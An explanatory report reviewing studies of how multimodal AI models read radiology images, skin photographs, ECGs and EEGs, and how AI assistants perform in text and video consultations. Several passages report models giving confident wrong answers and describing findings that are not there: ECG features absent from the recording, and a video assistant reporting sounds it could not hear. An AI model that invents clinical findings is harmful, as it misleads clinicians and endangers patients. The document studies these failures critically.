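Models have also improved on the residents' exam. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Payne and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored 80.0% on the written questions and 45.4% on those with images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.2% and 64.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely better than GPT-4 on the image questions. Even so, all five models scored higher overall (65.1% to 76.4%) than third-year residents had in the earlier study (61.9%).

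Those overall scores don't show that the models read scans better than residents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% overall but answered fewer than half of the image questions correctly, and the cited resident scores combine questions with and without images. Huang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the models, so the gaps between their scores may be due to chance.

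Liu and colleagues had radiologists check the models' explanations for each image question. The models named the type of scan and the part of the body correctly at least 99% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro identified the abnormality in 88.4% of cases and gave the correct location in 95.5%. The location score can be higher because the radiologists were judging written text, and a model can mention the right place without noticing anything abnormal there, for example because the question pointed to it.

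GPT-5.2 scored 89.9% on English questions and 68.1% on Chinese ones. The Chinese questions all came from exams for senior specialists, while the English ones came from other sources, so the gap may be due more to the exams than to the language.

### Hard cases that radiologists also attempted

Researchers at Ashoka University in India wrote a harder test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). They chose 50 cases that separate experienced radiologists from beginners and keep the cases private, so models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. GPT-5, the best model of September 2025, scored 30%.

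Two months later, the team tested Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 51% through the web interface and an average of 57% over three runs with more reasoning. The web score is only three points out of 50 ahead of the trainees. The gain over GPT-5 is much larger, and one case suggests that it came at least partly from better image reading. GPT-5 had missed an inflamed appendix and instead diagnosed a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described it as widened and filled with fluid, noted that its wall had taken up contrast dye and the surrounding fat had changed, and diagnosed appendicitis.

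The second version has 200 cases and also tests how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000 points.

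The radiologists scored 988.7, while the best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The models also included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and Muse Spark was best at recognizing which cases to pass to a radiologist.

This scoring can reward a model for answering less often. Suppose a model always answers with full confidence, gaining 10 points for each case it gets right and losing 10 for each it gets wrong. With 120 right and 80 wrong, it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,200 − 400 = 800, even though it would be no better at reading scans. The Ashoka team says several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less. Openly available and medical models were especially likely to attempt nearly every case and give confident wrong answers.

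Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models and came close to the radiologists, although it had been at least 26 points behind radiologists on the first version of the test. The different cases or the new rules could explain the smaller gap. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so it can score higher on accuracy than a radiologist who admits to being unsure. The confidence-weighted score better indicates how safe a reader would be, at least if a hospital can ask someone else when the reader says "I don't know."

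The most recent evidence on general models comes from outside medicine. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In results published in November 2026, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across closely related versions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. That percentage depends partly on how many of the tasks were visual, and counting mugs is very different from finding a tumor. Still, the results suggest that vision was a weak point for leading models late in 2026.

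### From one chosen image to a complete scan

An exam question usually shows one or a few images in which something is wrong, so its author has already done most of the searching. A radiologist reading a CT scan has to look through hundreds of slices, adjust the brightness to bring out different tissues, compare the scan with older ones and consider that the patient may be healthy.

Searching a whole scan also creates more chances to make a mistake. If a model raises a false alarm on 1% of normal slices and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 300 normal slices is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The true figure would be lower because neighboring slices look alike and errors would cluster, but a good score on single slices still doesn't guarantee a usable reading of the whole scan.

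*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured how images affect diagnostic performance using RadM-Bench, a set of 360 teaching cases in English and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. For the routine cases, each model received the patient's history alone, the history with images selected by a radiologist, or the history with the complete CT or MRI series as a video or stack of images.

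The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results reflect the models of early 2025. Each model listed five diagnoses per case. Two radiologists gave each diagnosis 1 point for naming the right class of disease, 2 for a partly specific answer and 3 for a complete one. Points counted for less further down the list, so a complete diagnosis in third place earned 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points. Each case received the score of its highest-scoring diagnosis.

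The selected images improved every model's score by 20% to 139% over the history alone. But all eight models that could process the full series did 5% to 31% worse with it than with the selected images. The full series contained more information, but the models evidently could not find what mattered in it. When given only a fifth of the frames, eight of ten models still did worse than with the selected images, and the other two gained about 2%.

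Even the full series was easier than real practice, because a radiologist had set the brightness to suit the disease. But the researchers had converted the scans to compressed video, which may have removed some detail. The experiment also can't show how much newer models have improved at searching.

The commercial models did worse on routine cases than on teaching cases, though several Chinese models did not. With selected images, o3 averaged 1.14 points on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine cases, slightly below the 0.8 it would earn by always listing the right class of disease second. When the researchers translated the Chinese histories into English, all ten models scored even lower, so language doesn't explain the drop. The teaching cases came from Eurorad, a public website, so the models may have scored higher on them because the cases were in their training data.

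Answer options also make exams easier. In *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) tested four models in November 2025 on 208 medical school questions about scans, tissue slides and surgical images. They removed nearly all the clinical context and gave credit for a question only if the model answered it correctly three times in a row. GPT-5.1 scored 75.5%, Gemini 2.5 59.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.8% and Grok 4 34.6%.

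GPT-5.1 answered 67.8% of the short-answer questions correctly and, judging from the totals, about 85% of the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The two formats used different questions, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. Radiologists write reports without a list of answers to choose from, so the short-answer format is closer to their work in this respect.

Free-text answers are harder to grade, which makes their scores less certain. In *MedReaMM*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 625 difficult published cases, with an average of 2.8 images each, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. They graded the same GPT-4.1 answers in two ways. The main diagnosis was among the model's first five suggestions in 54.2% of cases when they matched standard disease codes, but in 44.3% when they compared the meaning of the words.

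### Long cases with text and images

Two larger tests combine images with a full case history. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinMM-Bench, which is built from 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 images. A model receives each case in stages, five or six on average, and can revise its diagnosis as new information arrives. Two language models grade the final diagnosis as wrong (0), partly correct (1) or completely correct (2), and the score is the average of their grades.

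The researchers tested 15 models. GPT-5 at medium reasoning did best, with an average score of 1.14 and a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04. The best openly available model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 0.72 and was completely correct in 11.2% of cases. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also the judges, so they graded their own answers, which may have favored them.

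The 15 models averaged 0.76 on dermatology cases and 0.65 on radiology cases. Radiology had the lowest average of any specialty, and neurology had the highest, at 0.95. Internal medicine was almost as low as radiology, at 0.67, so reliance on images can't be the only thing that makes a specialty hard, but internal medicine had only 23 cases, compared with 679 in radiology. Published case reports also favor rare diseases, so a radiology case may be hard because few doctors have seen the disease.

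The models made several kinds of errors. One misread a scan, mistaking gas in the colon for gas in the gallbladder, and diagnosed a dangerous infection. Another suspected melanoma under a nail and kept that diagnosis, giving too little weight to later images and a tissue examination that pointed to a benign tumor. Yang and colleagues don't count how often each kind of error occurred, so their examples don't show whether perception or reasoning is the larger problem.

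Orthopedic surgeons also rely on scans, along with how an injury happened and how a joint moves. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined 203 cases from eight Chinese hospitals with exam questions to make the 1,245-question Bones and Joints (B&J) Benchmark. They tested 11 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and six text-only models. The best models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions but barely reached 60% on open questions that required them to combine text and images.

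The drop of about 30 points again reflects several changes at once. Many of the multiple-choice questions come from national exams and test textbook knowledge, while the open-ended ones ask for a diagnosis, a treatment plan or the reasons behind them in a real case. Surgeons may also reasonably choose different treatments, so a model can give a defensible plan that differs from the answer key.

The B&J Benchmark tests more directly whether models check the image. Wang, Yuan and colleagues paired a patient's history with a scan of the wrong part of the body, such as a knee injury with a shoulder MRI. A model passed only if it pointed out the mismatch. The VLMs often ignored the scan and diagnosed the injury suggested by the text, such as a torn knee ligament. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at noticing mismatches.

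### General models and systems trained for one task

Developers can also train an image classifier solely to make one decision, such as whether a mole is cancerous, though it can't take a patient's history or explain its answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* (Abu-Dayeh, Cazzato and Giubellino, 2026) reviews such systems for skin biopsies, which pathologists examine under a microscope.

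In a 2022 study by Brinker and colleagues, classifiers trained on slides of 50 melanomas and 50 harmless moles were 92% accurate, while 18 expert pathologists averaged 90.3%. Classifiers for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, detected about 98% of tumors at three centers and identified 97% to 99% of tumor-free samples as tumor-free. Inflammatory skin diseases are harder to classify because they look alike under the microscope and pathologists often need the patient's history. One system was 85% accurate at sorting slides into three patterns of inflammation.

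These scores are far higher than the 24.7% that GPT-4.1 achieved on hospital photographs, but the tasks are hardly comparable. A classifier choosing between melanoma and a mole would be right half the time by guessing on an evenly split test, whereas GPT-4.1 had to name one of many possible skin diseases from photographs, without a biopsy. A fair comparison would give both systems the same slides and the same two choices.

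Broad medical training has helped models less than training on a single task. SkinGPT-4 was the weakest model on the hospital photographs, despite its training in dermatology, and the general-purpose GPT-4.1 was the strongest. On ClinMM-Bench, the small version of MedGemma averaged 0.49 points, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. The larger versions averaged 0.61 and 0.59, respectively. MedGemma improved far more when Google fine-tuned it on one set of tissue images, which suggests that examples of the exact task help more than broad medical training.

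A specialized classifier can also look more useful in a test than it would be in a laboratory. Brinker and colleagues' classifiers had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90%. If 50 of every 1,000 slides in a laboratory were melanomas, the classifiers would detect 47 and raise 95 false alarms, so only a third of their warnings would be correct. They would also label every other kind of tumor as a melanoma or a mole, whereas a pathologist can say it is neither.

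## Heart tracings, brain waves and bedside monitors

Adding an electrocardiogram (ECG) to a patient's record can improve a model's predictions, but the gain varies widely and probably depends on how much the record already contains. General language models are still poor at reading the tracing themselves.

The evidence on waveforms is much thinner than that on images. Two of the most detailed comparisons of records with and without waveforms come from one research group and one Boston hospital, and both use a single ten-second ECG instead of hours of monitoring. Classifiers built only for ECGs have a longer history, and some match cardiologists at sorting tracings into diagnoses, according to *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

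### What a signal contains

Each heartbeat normally produces three main features on an ECG: a small P wave as the upper chambers contract, a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers contract, and a T wave as they recover. Doctors look at the shapes of these features, the time between them and how both change from beat to beat, but a patient's record often includes only a heart rate.

Suppose one patient's heartbeats are all 800 milliseconds apart, while the gaps between another's alternate between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds, which can happen when every second beat comes too early. The average interval is 800 milliseconds for both, so both have a heart rate of 60,000 / 800 = 75 beats per minute. The standard deviation of the intervals is 0 for the first patient and 200 milliseconds for the second, but a record that stores only the heart rate doesn't show this difference.

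An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Sleep specialists divide the recording into 30-second segments and assign each a sleep stage, based partly on the frequency and size of the waves. A report that gives only the total time in each stage leaves out how often the patient woke and what the waves looked like.

Records also miss brief events. Suppose a nurse charts a patient's average arterial pressure every hour and records 75 mmHg at both 2:00 and 3:00, but from 2:20 to 2:30 the pressure drops to 50, which is dangerously low. A monitor that stores a value every five seconds would have 120 readings from those ten minutes, while the chart would have none. If a ten-minute drop starts at a random time, the chance that an hourly reading falls within it is 10/60, or 17%, so hourly charting misses 83% of such drops and half-hourly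 charting misses 67%.

Averaging the monitor's readings wouldn't help much, since the mean for the hour is (50 × 75 + 10 × 50) / 60 = 71 mmHg. Storing the lowest value would show how far the pressure fell, but not whether the fall lasted ten minutes or five seconds. Real charts may catch more than the chart in this example, because a nurse who responds to a monitor's alarm may chart an extra reading. Even so, in the study of children on ECMO, the monitor data contained four times as many windows of low pressure as the chart.

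A ten-second ECG can miss brief events too. If a patient has two 30-second bursts of abnormal rhythm a day, an ECG taken at a random time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlapping with one of them.

### Predictions from the record, the tracing or both

Lopez Alcaraz, Bouma and Strodthoff (2024), in *Enhancing clinical decision support with physiological waveforms*, used MIMIC-IV data on 71,098 emergency patients who had an ECG within 90 minutes of arriving. Their models used data from those 90 minutes to predict 1,428 diagnosis codes and 15 kinds of deterioration, such as cardiac arrest, admission to intensive care and death. The record supplied 470 values, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and their trends. The table gives the average AUROC.

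| Input | Type of model | Diagnoses | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Decision trees | 0.747 | 0.837 |
| Eight ECG measurements only | Decision trees | 0.637 | 0.739 |
| ECG waveform only | Neural network | 0.768 | 0.857 |
| Record and ECG measurements | Decision trees | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| Record and ECG waveform | Neural network | 0.826 | 0.912 |

Adding the waveform to the record raised the average by 0.078 for diagnoses and 0.075 for deterioration. Part of these large gains may come from the change of model, since the researchers used decision trees for the record alone and a neural network for the record and waveform together. When they kept the decision trees and added only the eight ECG measurements, the gains were 0.021 and 0.029.

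The waveform alone did slightly better than all 470 values from the record. In their discussion, the researchers write that the record was better at predicting deterioration, but their results show the opposite. The 470 values did not include the patient's complaint or the doctors' notes. A language model that reads "crushing chest pain" already has a strong clue to a heart attack, so an ECG might add less to a full written record than it did to these values.

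A high AUROC doesn't always mean the model detected the condition itself. The combined model scored 0.916 for an open scalp wound and 0.936 for a broken neck. Neither injury appears on an ECG or in a blood test, so the model was probably identifying the kind of patient who tends to fall.

#### A smaller gain in intensive care

The same group found that adding an ECG helped much less when the record was richer. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) studied 27,062 intensive care patients from the same hospital. They used one ten-second ECG and 801 values from the record to predict 33 outcomes, including death, organ failure and the use of various drugs. They report that adding the ECG raised the average AUROC from 0.858 to 0.865, and that the gain was statistically significant for 14 of the 33 outcomes.

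The first of those averages doesn't match their individual scores, which average 0.850 without the ECG, so the gain may be 0.015 instead of 0.007. Either gain is small, and two outcomes account for about 40% of the 0.015. Adding the ECG raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.759 for severe lack of oxygen and from 0.810 to 0.918 for cardiac arrest. But only 204 of the 63,001 samples preceded a cardiac arrest, and the researchers tested on a twentieth of the data, so the cardiac arrest result is based on about ten cases.

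For some outcomes, adding the ECG made little difference because the record already contained most of the useful information. The AUROC for needing a ventilator in the next 24 hours was 0.970 without the ECG and 0.972 with it. The record showed whether the patient was already on a ventilator, and most patients on one still need it a few hours later. For kidney failure, the AUROC was 0.848 without the ECG and 0.846 with it, which makes sense because the record included creatinine and other blood tests of kidney function.

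The contrast between the two studies suggests that a waveform adds most early on, before doctors have many test results, but it doesn't prove this because the studies also differ in their outcomes and models. The comparison in the intensive care study is fairer because its record-only and combined models used the same kind of neural network for the record.

López Alcaraz and colleagues also gave 20 of the intensive care cases to four clinicians, who saw the ECG, and to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only the record. Each clinician and language model predicted four outcomes. The combined model outperformed the clinicians in 9 of 16 comparisons and the language models in 5 of 8. Twenty cases are too few to rank them, but the results don't suggest that lacking the ECG put the language models at a great disadvantage.

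Neither study shows that the gain would carry over to another hospital. The researchers found no public dataset from elsewhere with comparable records and waveforms for testing the intensive care model. Some outcomes also depend on local conditions and doctors' choices. Admission to intensive care depends partly on how many beds are free, and doctors differ in when they start a drug, so a model may learn one hospital's practices along with the signs of illness.

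### Findings that nobody writes down

In the emergency study, a model given only the eight measurements of the waves' timing and direction had an average AUROC of 0.637 for diagnoses, compared with 0.768 for a model given the full waveform. The two models were of different types, but the gap is large enough that much of it probably comes from information in the shape of the waves, which the measurements leave out. A cardiologist couldn't include all of this information in a longer report, because some of the patterns have no name.

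The best-known example is detecting a weakly pumping heart. Developers collect ECGs from patients who also had a heart ultrasound, which measures how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, and train a network to predict the ultrasound result from the ECG. The network can learn faint differences that no doctor has described, because the correct answers come from the ultrasound rather than from doctors' readings of the ECG.

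*ECG-LLM* (2026) extends this approach by connecting a network that reads the ECG signal to a language model, which answers questions in words. In the paper's examples, the model estimates how strongly the heart pumps, the size of its chambers and the pressure in the lungs' arteries, along with the usual rhythm findings. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model is right.

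When the researchers supplied no ECG, the model responded with a request for one, unlike the general models that produced readings of tracings they had not been given. When the researchers supplied random noise, the model's answer became incoherent. Its answers therefore depend on the signal, but a safer model would have flagged the recording as unusable.

### Three ways to give a tracing to a language model

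A developer can give the language model a written reading of the ECG, a picture of the tracing, or the signal itself through an encoder.

A written reading of the recording is the simplest input, and any language model can use it. Developers can also write out the voltages as text, but a standard ten-second ECG then takes about 80,000 tokens, according to *OpenTSLM* (2025), and training on one example needs more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

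A picture of the tracing lets developers use an ordinary vision-language model, but resizing it can remove small differences in timing. If a ten-second tracing fills the width of MedGemma's 896-pixel square, each pixel covers about 11 milliseconds. A QRS complex of 100 milliseconds is normal, while one of 120 milliseconds usually means that the electrical signal is spreading too slowly, but their widths in the picture differ by less than two pixels.

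A signal encoder works much like an image encoder, but it takes short pieces of the recording instead of image patches. If a lead has 1,000 samples and each piece covers 10, the encoder produces 100 vectors for that lead and 1,200 for all 12 leads. *OpenTSLM* tested two ways to connect the encoder to the language model. Soft prompting places the vectors among the words of the question, so longer recordings take up more of the model's input. Cross-attention first compresses the vectors to a fixed number, then feeds them into the language model through extra layers.

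Encoders have drawbacks too. *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can turn the vectors back into a waveform to check what the model received, and that developers have to repeat the training that links the encoder to the language model whenever they switch to a new language model. General-purpose encoders may also blur the differences between leads, which doctors use to tell which part of the heart is damaged. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) proposes an encoder that tracks which lead and time each piece of signal came from.

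#### Direct comparisons

*OpenTSLM* compared these inputs by having the model name the stage of sleep from EEG segments and answer questions about ECGs. The F1 scores for sleep are out of 100.

| Input and model | Sleep stage, F1 | ECG questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as text, GPT-4o | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| Numbers as text, best small model after training | 9.1 | Ran out of memory |
| Picture, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 33.3 |
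| Picture, small model after training | 18.6 | 38.1 |
| Encoder with soft prompting, 1-billion-parameter model | 69.9 | 35.5 |
| Encoder with cross-attention, 3-billion-parameter model | 45.5 | 46.3 |

The encoder's advantage on sleep is too large to dismiss, since a small model trained on pictures of the same signals scored only 18.6. On ECG questions the advantage is modest, and the model trained on pictures did better than one of the two encoder models. GPT-4o is a 2024 model with no special training, so we can infer little from its scores about current general models. Identifying a sleep stage is also much simpler than diagnosing epilepsy or brain damage from an EEG.

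In *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, Han, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared signal encoders and pictures with another kind of text. They converted voltages to letters and merged common sequences of letters into single tokens, which makes the text much shorter. Using small language models, they found 15 statistically significant wins across their datasets and measures, nine for letters, four for a signal encoder and two for pictures. But the differences were small. On one benchmark, the model's answer exactly matched the reference 17.1% of the time with letters, 16.6% with the best picture encoder and 16.1% with the best signal encoder.

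The comparison also unfairly favored the letters, because Han and colleagues compressed each picture or signal into a single token but normally kept at least 500 tokens for the letters. When they halved the total input length to 512 tokens, accuracy with the letters on another dataset fell from 11.1% to 2.5%, well below the other methods.

They then added slight noise to the recordings, which changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 percentage points. They suggest this is because the language models were making little use of the signal. That may be true, but a cardiologist would also give the same answer after such a small disturbance. Replacing the ECG with another patient's is a better test of whether the models use the signal.

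*ECG-aBcDe* (2025) reports that language models with fewer than 1 billion parameters had difficulty with the timing of the waves when heart tracings were written as text. The models did better when the text included the time between points, with lowercase letters for the height of the wave and uppercase letters for the time elapsed. Larger models may not need this encoding.

### How language models read ECGs

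Oh and colleagues tested whether models can support an ECG diagnosis with evidence from the tracing. Their benchmark has 6,443 ECGs from two public collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, and covers 17 diagnoses. The model first answers a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. It then chooses a criterion, decides whether the ECG meets it, picks out the relevant lead, wave or measurement, and decides whether the diagnosis is established. It repeats these steps for each finding that the diagnosis requires.

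GPT-5.2 answered 68% of the opening questions correctly on PTB-XL and 64% on MIMIC-IV-ECG, two collections of heart tracings. Guessing would score 50%. ECG-R1, a specialist model, reached 86% and 80%, but its developers had trained it on both collections. No model completed more than 7% of the cases without a mistake. On a sample of 147 cases, a general practitioner completed 51% to 56% and an internist 71% to 76%.

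The completion rates make the gap between the models and the physicians look larger than it is on each step. A case takes about eight steps on average, so a reader who gets each step right 96% of the time, independently, will complete 0.96⁸ = 72% of cases, while one who gets 70% of steps right will complete only 6%. Still, the models were much worse than the physicians at the steps that require looking closely. On the PTB-XL sample, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right criterion 96% of the time but the right range for a measurement only 36% of the time. The physicians chose the right range at least 95% of the time.

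Gemini 3 Flash's few successes are also weak evidence that it read the tracing. It completed 6.8% of the PTB-XL cases when given the right ECG, 5.4% when given one from a patient with a different diagnosis, and 2.5% when given none. The ECG did affect its answers to the opening questions, where its accuracy fell from 64% to 55% when Oh and colleagues removed the tracing.

The models did much better when they were given the correct findings in words. With these findings, Gemini 3 Flash made the right final decision in 92% of the PTB-XL cases when it also saw the ECG and 93% when it did not. A correct written reading would therefore help this model more than a picture of the tracing, as in the experiment on staging throat tumors from MRI. The benchmark leaves out noisy and borderline ECGs, which are the hardest to read correctly.

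#### Convincing explanations of features that aren't there

In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) checked the models' explanations against the recordings. An AI agent listed the ECG features mentioned in each explanation and wrote code to look for them in the signal. The researchers separately checked whether the features matched medical references for the correct diagnosis.

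Claude Opus 4.5 was better at the medical reasoning than at describing the signal. In one case it correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep waves that weren't in the recording. OpenTSLM had the opposite problem. It correctly identified some upside-down T waves but didn't connect them with a thickened heart muscle. Across the models, final accuracy correlated much more strongly with the quality of the reasoning (0.70) than with the accuracy of the description (0.18), so a model can score well on diagnosis while describing the patient's ECG incorrectly.

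Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall balance, but the agent confirmed every feature in only about 15% of the model's explanations, compared with 67% of cardiologists' notes. Gemini's result was close to the 12% for notes that the researchers had deliberately reversed, for example by changing "wide" to "narrow". The comparison may be too harsh, because a long explanation fails if a single detail is wrong, and the agent confirmed at least half the features in most explanations.

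How well a model appears to perform can depend on the form of the test. *OpenTSLM* reports that cardiologists reviewed 84 explanations from its best ECG model and judged 92.9% correct or partly correct. Oh and colleagues tested a released model of the same design and size, which scored only 54% and 52% on their yes-or-no questions, about the same as guessing. Part of the difference is that the cardiologists gave credit for partly correct answers. They rated the model's recognition of ECG patterns positively in only 65.5% of their assessments. The model had also been trained on a different style of question, which may have lowered its score on the yes-or-no questions.

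#### Reading an ECG without being told what to look for

Doctors usually read an ECG without being asked about a particular disease. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) tested this harder task by having models report what they found in 4,396 ECGs. The tracings contained 2,569 instances of 11 important findings, such as an irregular rhythm or signs of a heart attack. Claude Opus 4.7 reported 9.6% of these instances, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%. LuminaECG-2B, a small model that the researchers had trained on ECGs, reported 50.8%.

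The leading models failed in different ways. Between 63% and 72% of the claims by Claude, GPT and the Qwen models were unsupported, while Gemini left out 64% of findings. For LuminaECG-2B, both rates were 21%. Its developers ran the comparison, but they kept the test ECGs out of its training, and a favorable choice of test would not easily explain a fivefold lead. The model would still be unsafe to use alone because it missed about half of the important findings.

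ECG-R1's results show that confirming a suggested diagnosis is much easier than finding one unprompted. It correctly answered 80% of Oh and colleagues' yes-or-no questions on MIMIC-IV-ECG, but *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* reports that it found only 1.1% of the important findings in that collection. Finding problems unprompted matters more to a hospital that wants software to catch unexpected heart attacks.

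#### ECGs compared with medical images

Models also tend to do worse on ECGs than on scans. In *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark of heart care, ECG reading was the weakest task, with an average score of 17.25 and a best score of 20.15. Scores for other heart images ranged from 35 to 52. The ECG and imaging tasks use different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder ECGs are. Cardiology was also one of the weaker specialties on CPC-Bench's image questions.

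*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 197 of them about ECGs. Some are ordinary questions about an image, some are paired with an image of the wrong type, and others contain a false assumption or suggest a wrong answer. Ten models averaged 42.6% on ECGs, 45.2% on chest X-rays, 45.8% on CT and 48.3% on MRI. Only tissue slides had a lower average than ECGs, at 40.4%.

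The small accuracy gap between ECGs and scans understates how much worse the models do on ECGs, because the ECG set has fewer of the hardest questions, those that suggest a wrong answer. The models averaged only 15.8% on these questions, which make up 16% of the ECG set and 27% of the CT set. If accuracy depended only on the type of question, the models would have averaged about 48% on ECGs and 44% on CT. They scored nearly 6 points lower than expected on ECGs and almost 2 points higher on CT. After adjusting for question type, ECGs are the weakest of the five image types.

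GPT-4o, the only commercial model among the ten, scored 62.4% on ECGs, slightly below the openly available Qwen3-VL 8B at 64.5%. The benchmark therefore shows that ECGs were difficult for older and smaller models, but not whether ECGs are still difficult for the leading models of late 2026.

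## Clinical trials and systems in use

The clearest evidence on whether an AI assistant needs to see and hear the patient comes from consultations with actors playing patients. When Google's researchers tested the same assistant by video and by text chat, video improved physical examination but made little difference to diagnosis. The completed studies with real patients described below all relied on text, and none compared it with other kinds of input.

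### Photographs and tracings in a chat

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical consultations. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) extended it to request and interpret three kinds of image during a chat: smartphone photographs of skin, ECG tracings and documents such as laboratory reports. The system keeps a summary of the patient and a list of possible diagnoses, and requests an image when it needs one to fill a gap in this information.

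The researchers prepared 105 scenarios. In each, a patient-actor had one chat with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Nineteen physicians in Canada and India took part, and three specialists graded each of the 210 chats. The skin photographs and ECGs were deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers wrote a history for each, so that a confident diagnosis would require both.

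Specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on 7 of 9 measures of handling images and on 29 of 32 other measures. Its diagnoses were also more accurate overall. But when Saab and colleagues analyzed skin photographs, ECGs and documents separately, AMIE's lead in accuracy was statistically significant only for documents, which consist mostly of text. The groups may have been too small to confirm a lead on the other two.

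Specialists preferred AMIE's interpretations of all three kinds of image, but they were grading a written chat, and AMIE tended to describe each image explicitly. In one example, a physician used the patient's photographs to reach a diagnosis but never discussed them.

ECGs were AMIE's clear weakness. In automated tests where a language model played the patient, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 98% of document cases, 84% of cases from one collection of skin photographs and 28% of ECG cases.

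Both AMIE and the physicians were more accurate when specialists judged that they had used the image well in their reasoning. Saab and colleagues take this to confirm that AMIE's advantage came partly from the images. However, the specialists knew the correct diagnosis and may have rated reasoning more favorably when it led to the right answer. Running a text-only AMIE on the same scenarios would have measured the images' contribution directly. The researchers instead compared images alone with images plus a conversation, which measures what the conversation adds.

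### The same assistant by video and by text

In a live video call, an AI assistant has to notice signs by itself and guide the patient through an examination. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system called AI co-clinician on this task. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios. They made 120 calls in all, divided among the system, a version without its planning component, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and three physicians.

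The physicians earned 73% of the available points for physical examination, and AI co-clinician earned 51%. For recognizing warning signs, the physicians earned 87% and AI co-clinician earned 67%. Both earned 92% for triage. The residents who played the patients also did the scoring, and they knew when they were talking to a doctor, which may have favored the physicians.

Some of the system's errors involved sight or touch. An actor playing a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the navel, but the system placed the pain higher up. It told another patient to "follow my finger", although it had no finger to show. It also sometimes reported findings that nobody had observed, such as sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. These invented findings resemble the mirages that models produce when an image is missing, except that this model had live video and invented what the video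 couldn't show. The system also watched a patient use an inhaler, noticed three mistakes in technique and corrected them, which would be hard to do by text.

A newer version of AMIE did better. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat and ten physicians by video on the same 100 scenarios. Fifteen professional actors played the patients, and 20 other physicians scored the 300 consultations, partly with a 20-point checklist for each case.

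| Measure | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist points for observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| All checklist points | 83% | 68% |

The physicians may have scored low for examination partly because their cameras were off, so they couldn't demonstrate a movement for the patient to copy. The researchers had asked them to turn the cameras off because AMIE had no face on screen.

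AMIE earned 75% of all checklist points by text, 8 percentage points fewer than by video. The gap was largest for observation and examination. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because an assistant that can't see the patient has little chance of earning points for observation. If a fifth of the checklist were about examination, a 40-point loss there would account for the entire difference. The actors also rated video easier to use than text (88% versus 71%).

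AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was similar by video and by text, but this is weak evidence that video adds nothing to diagnosis. Nagda and colleagues left out skin conditions, children and signs that actors can't imitate, which excluded many cases in which seeing the patient matters most. The actors playing patients had also learned which signs to portray, and could probably describe them in a chat better than real patients could.

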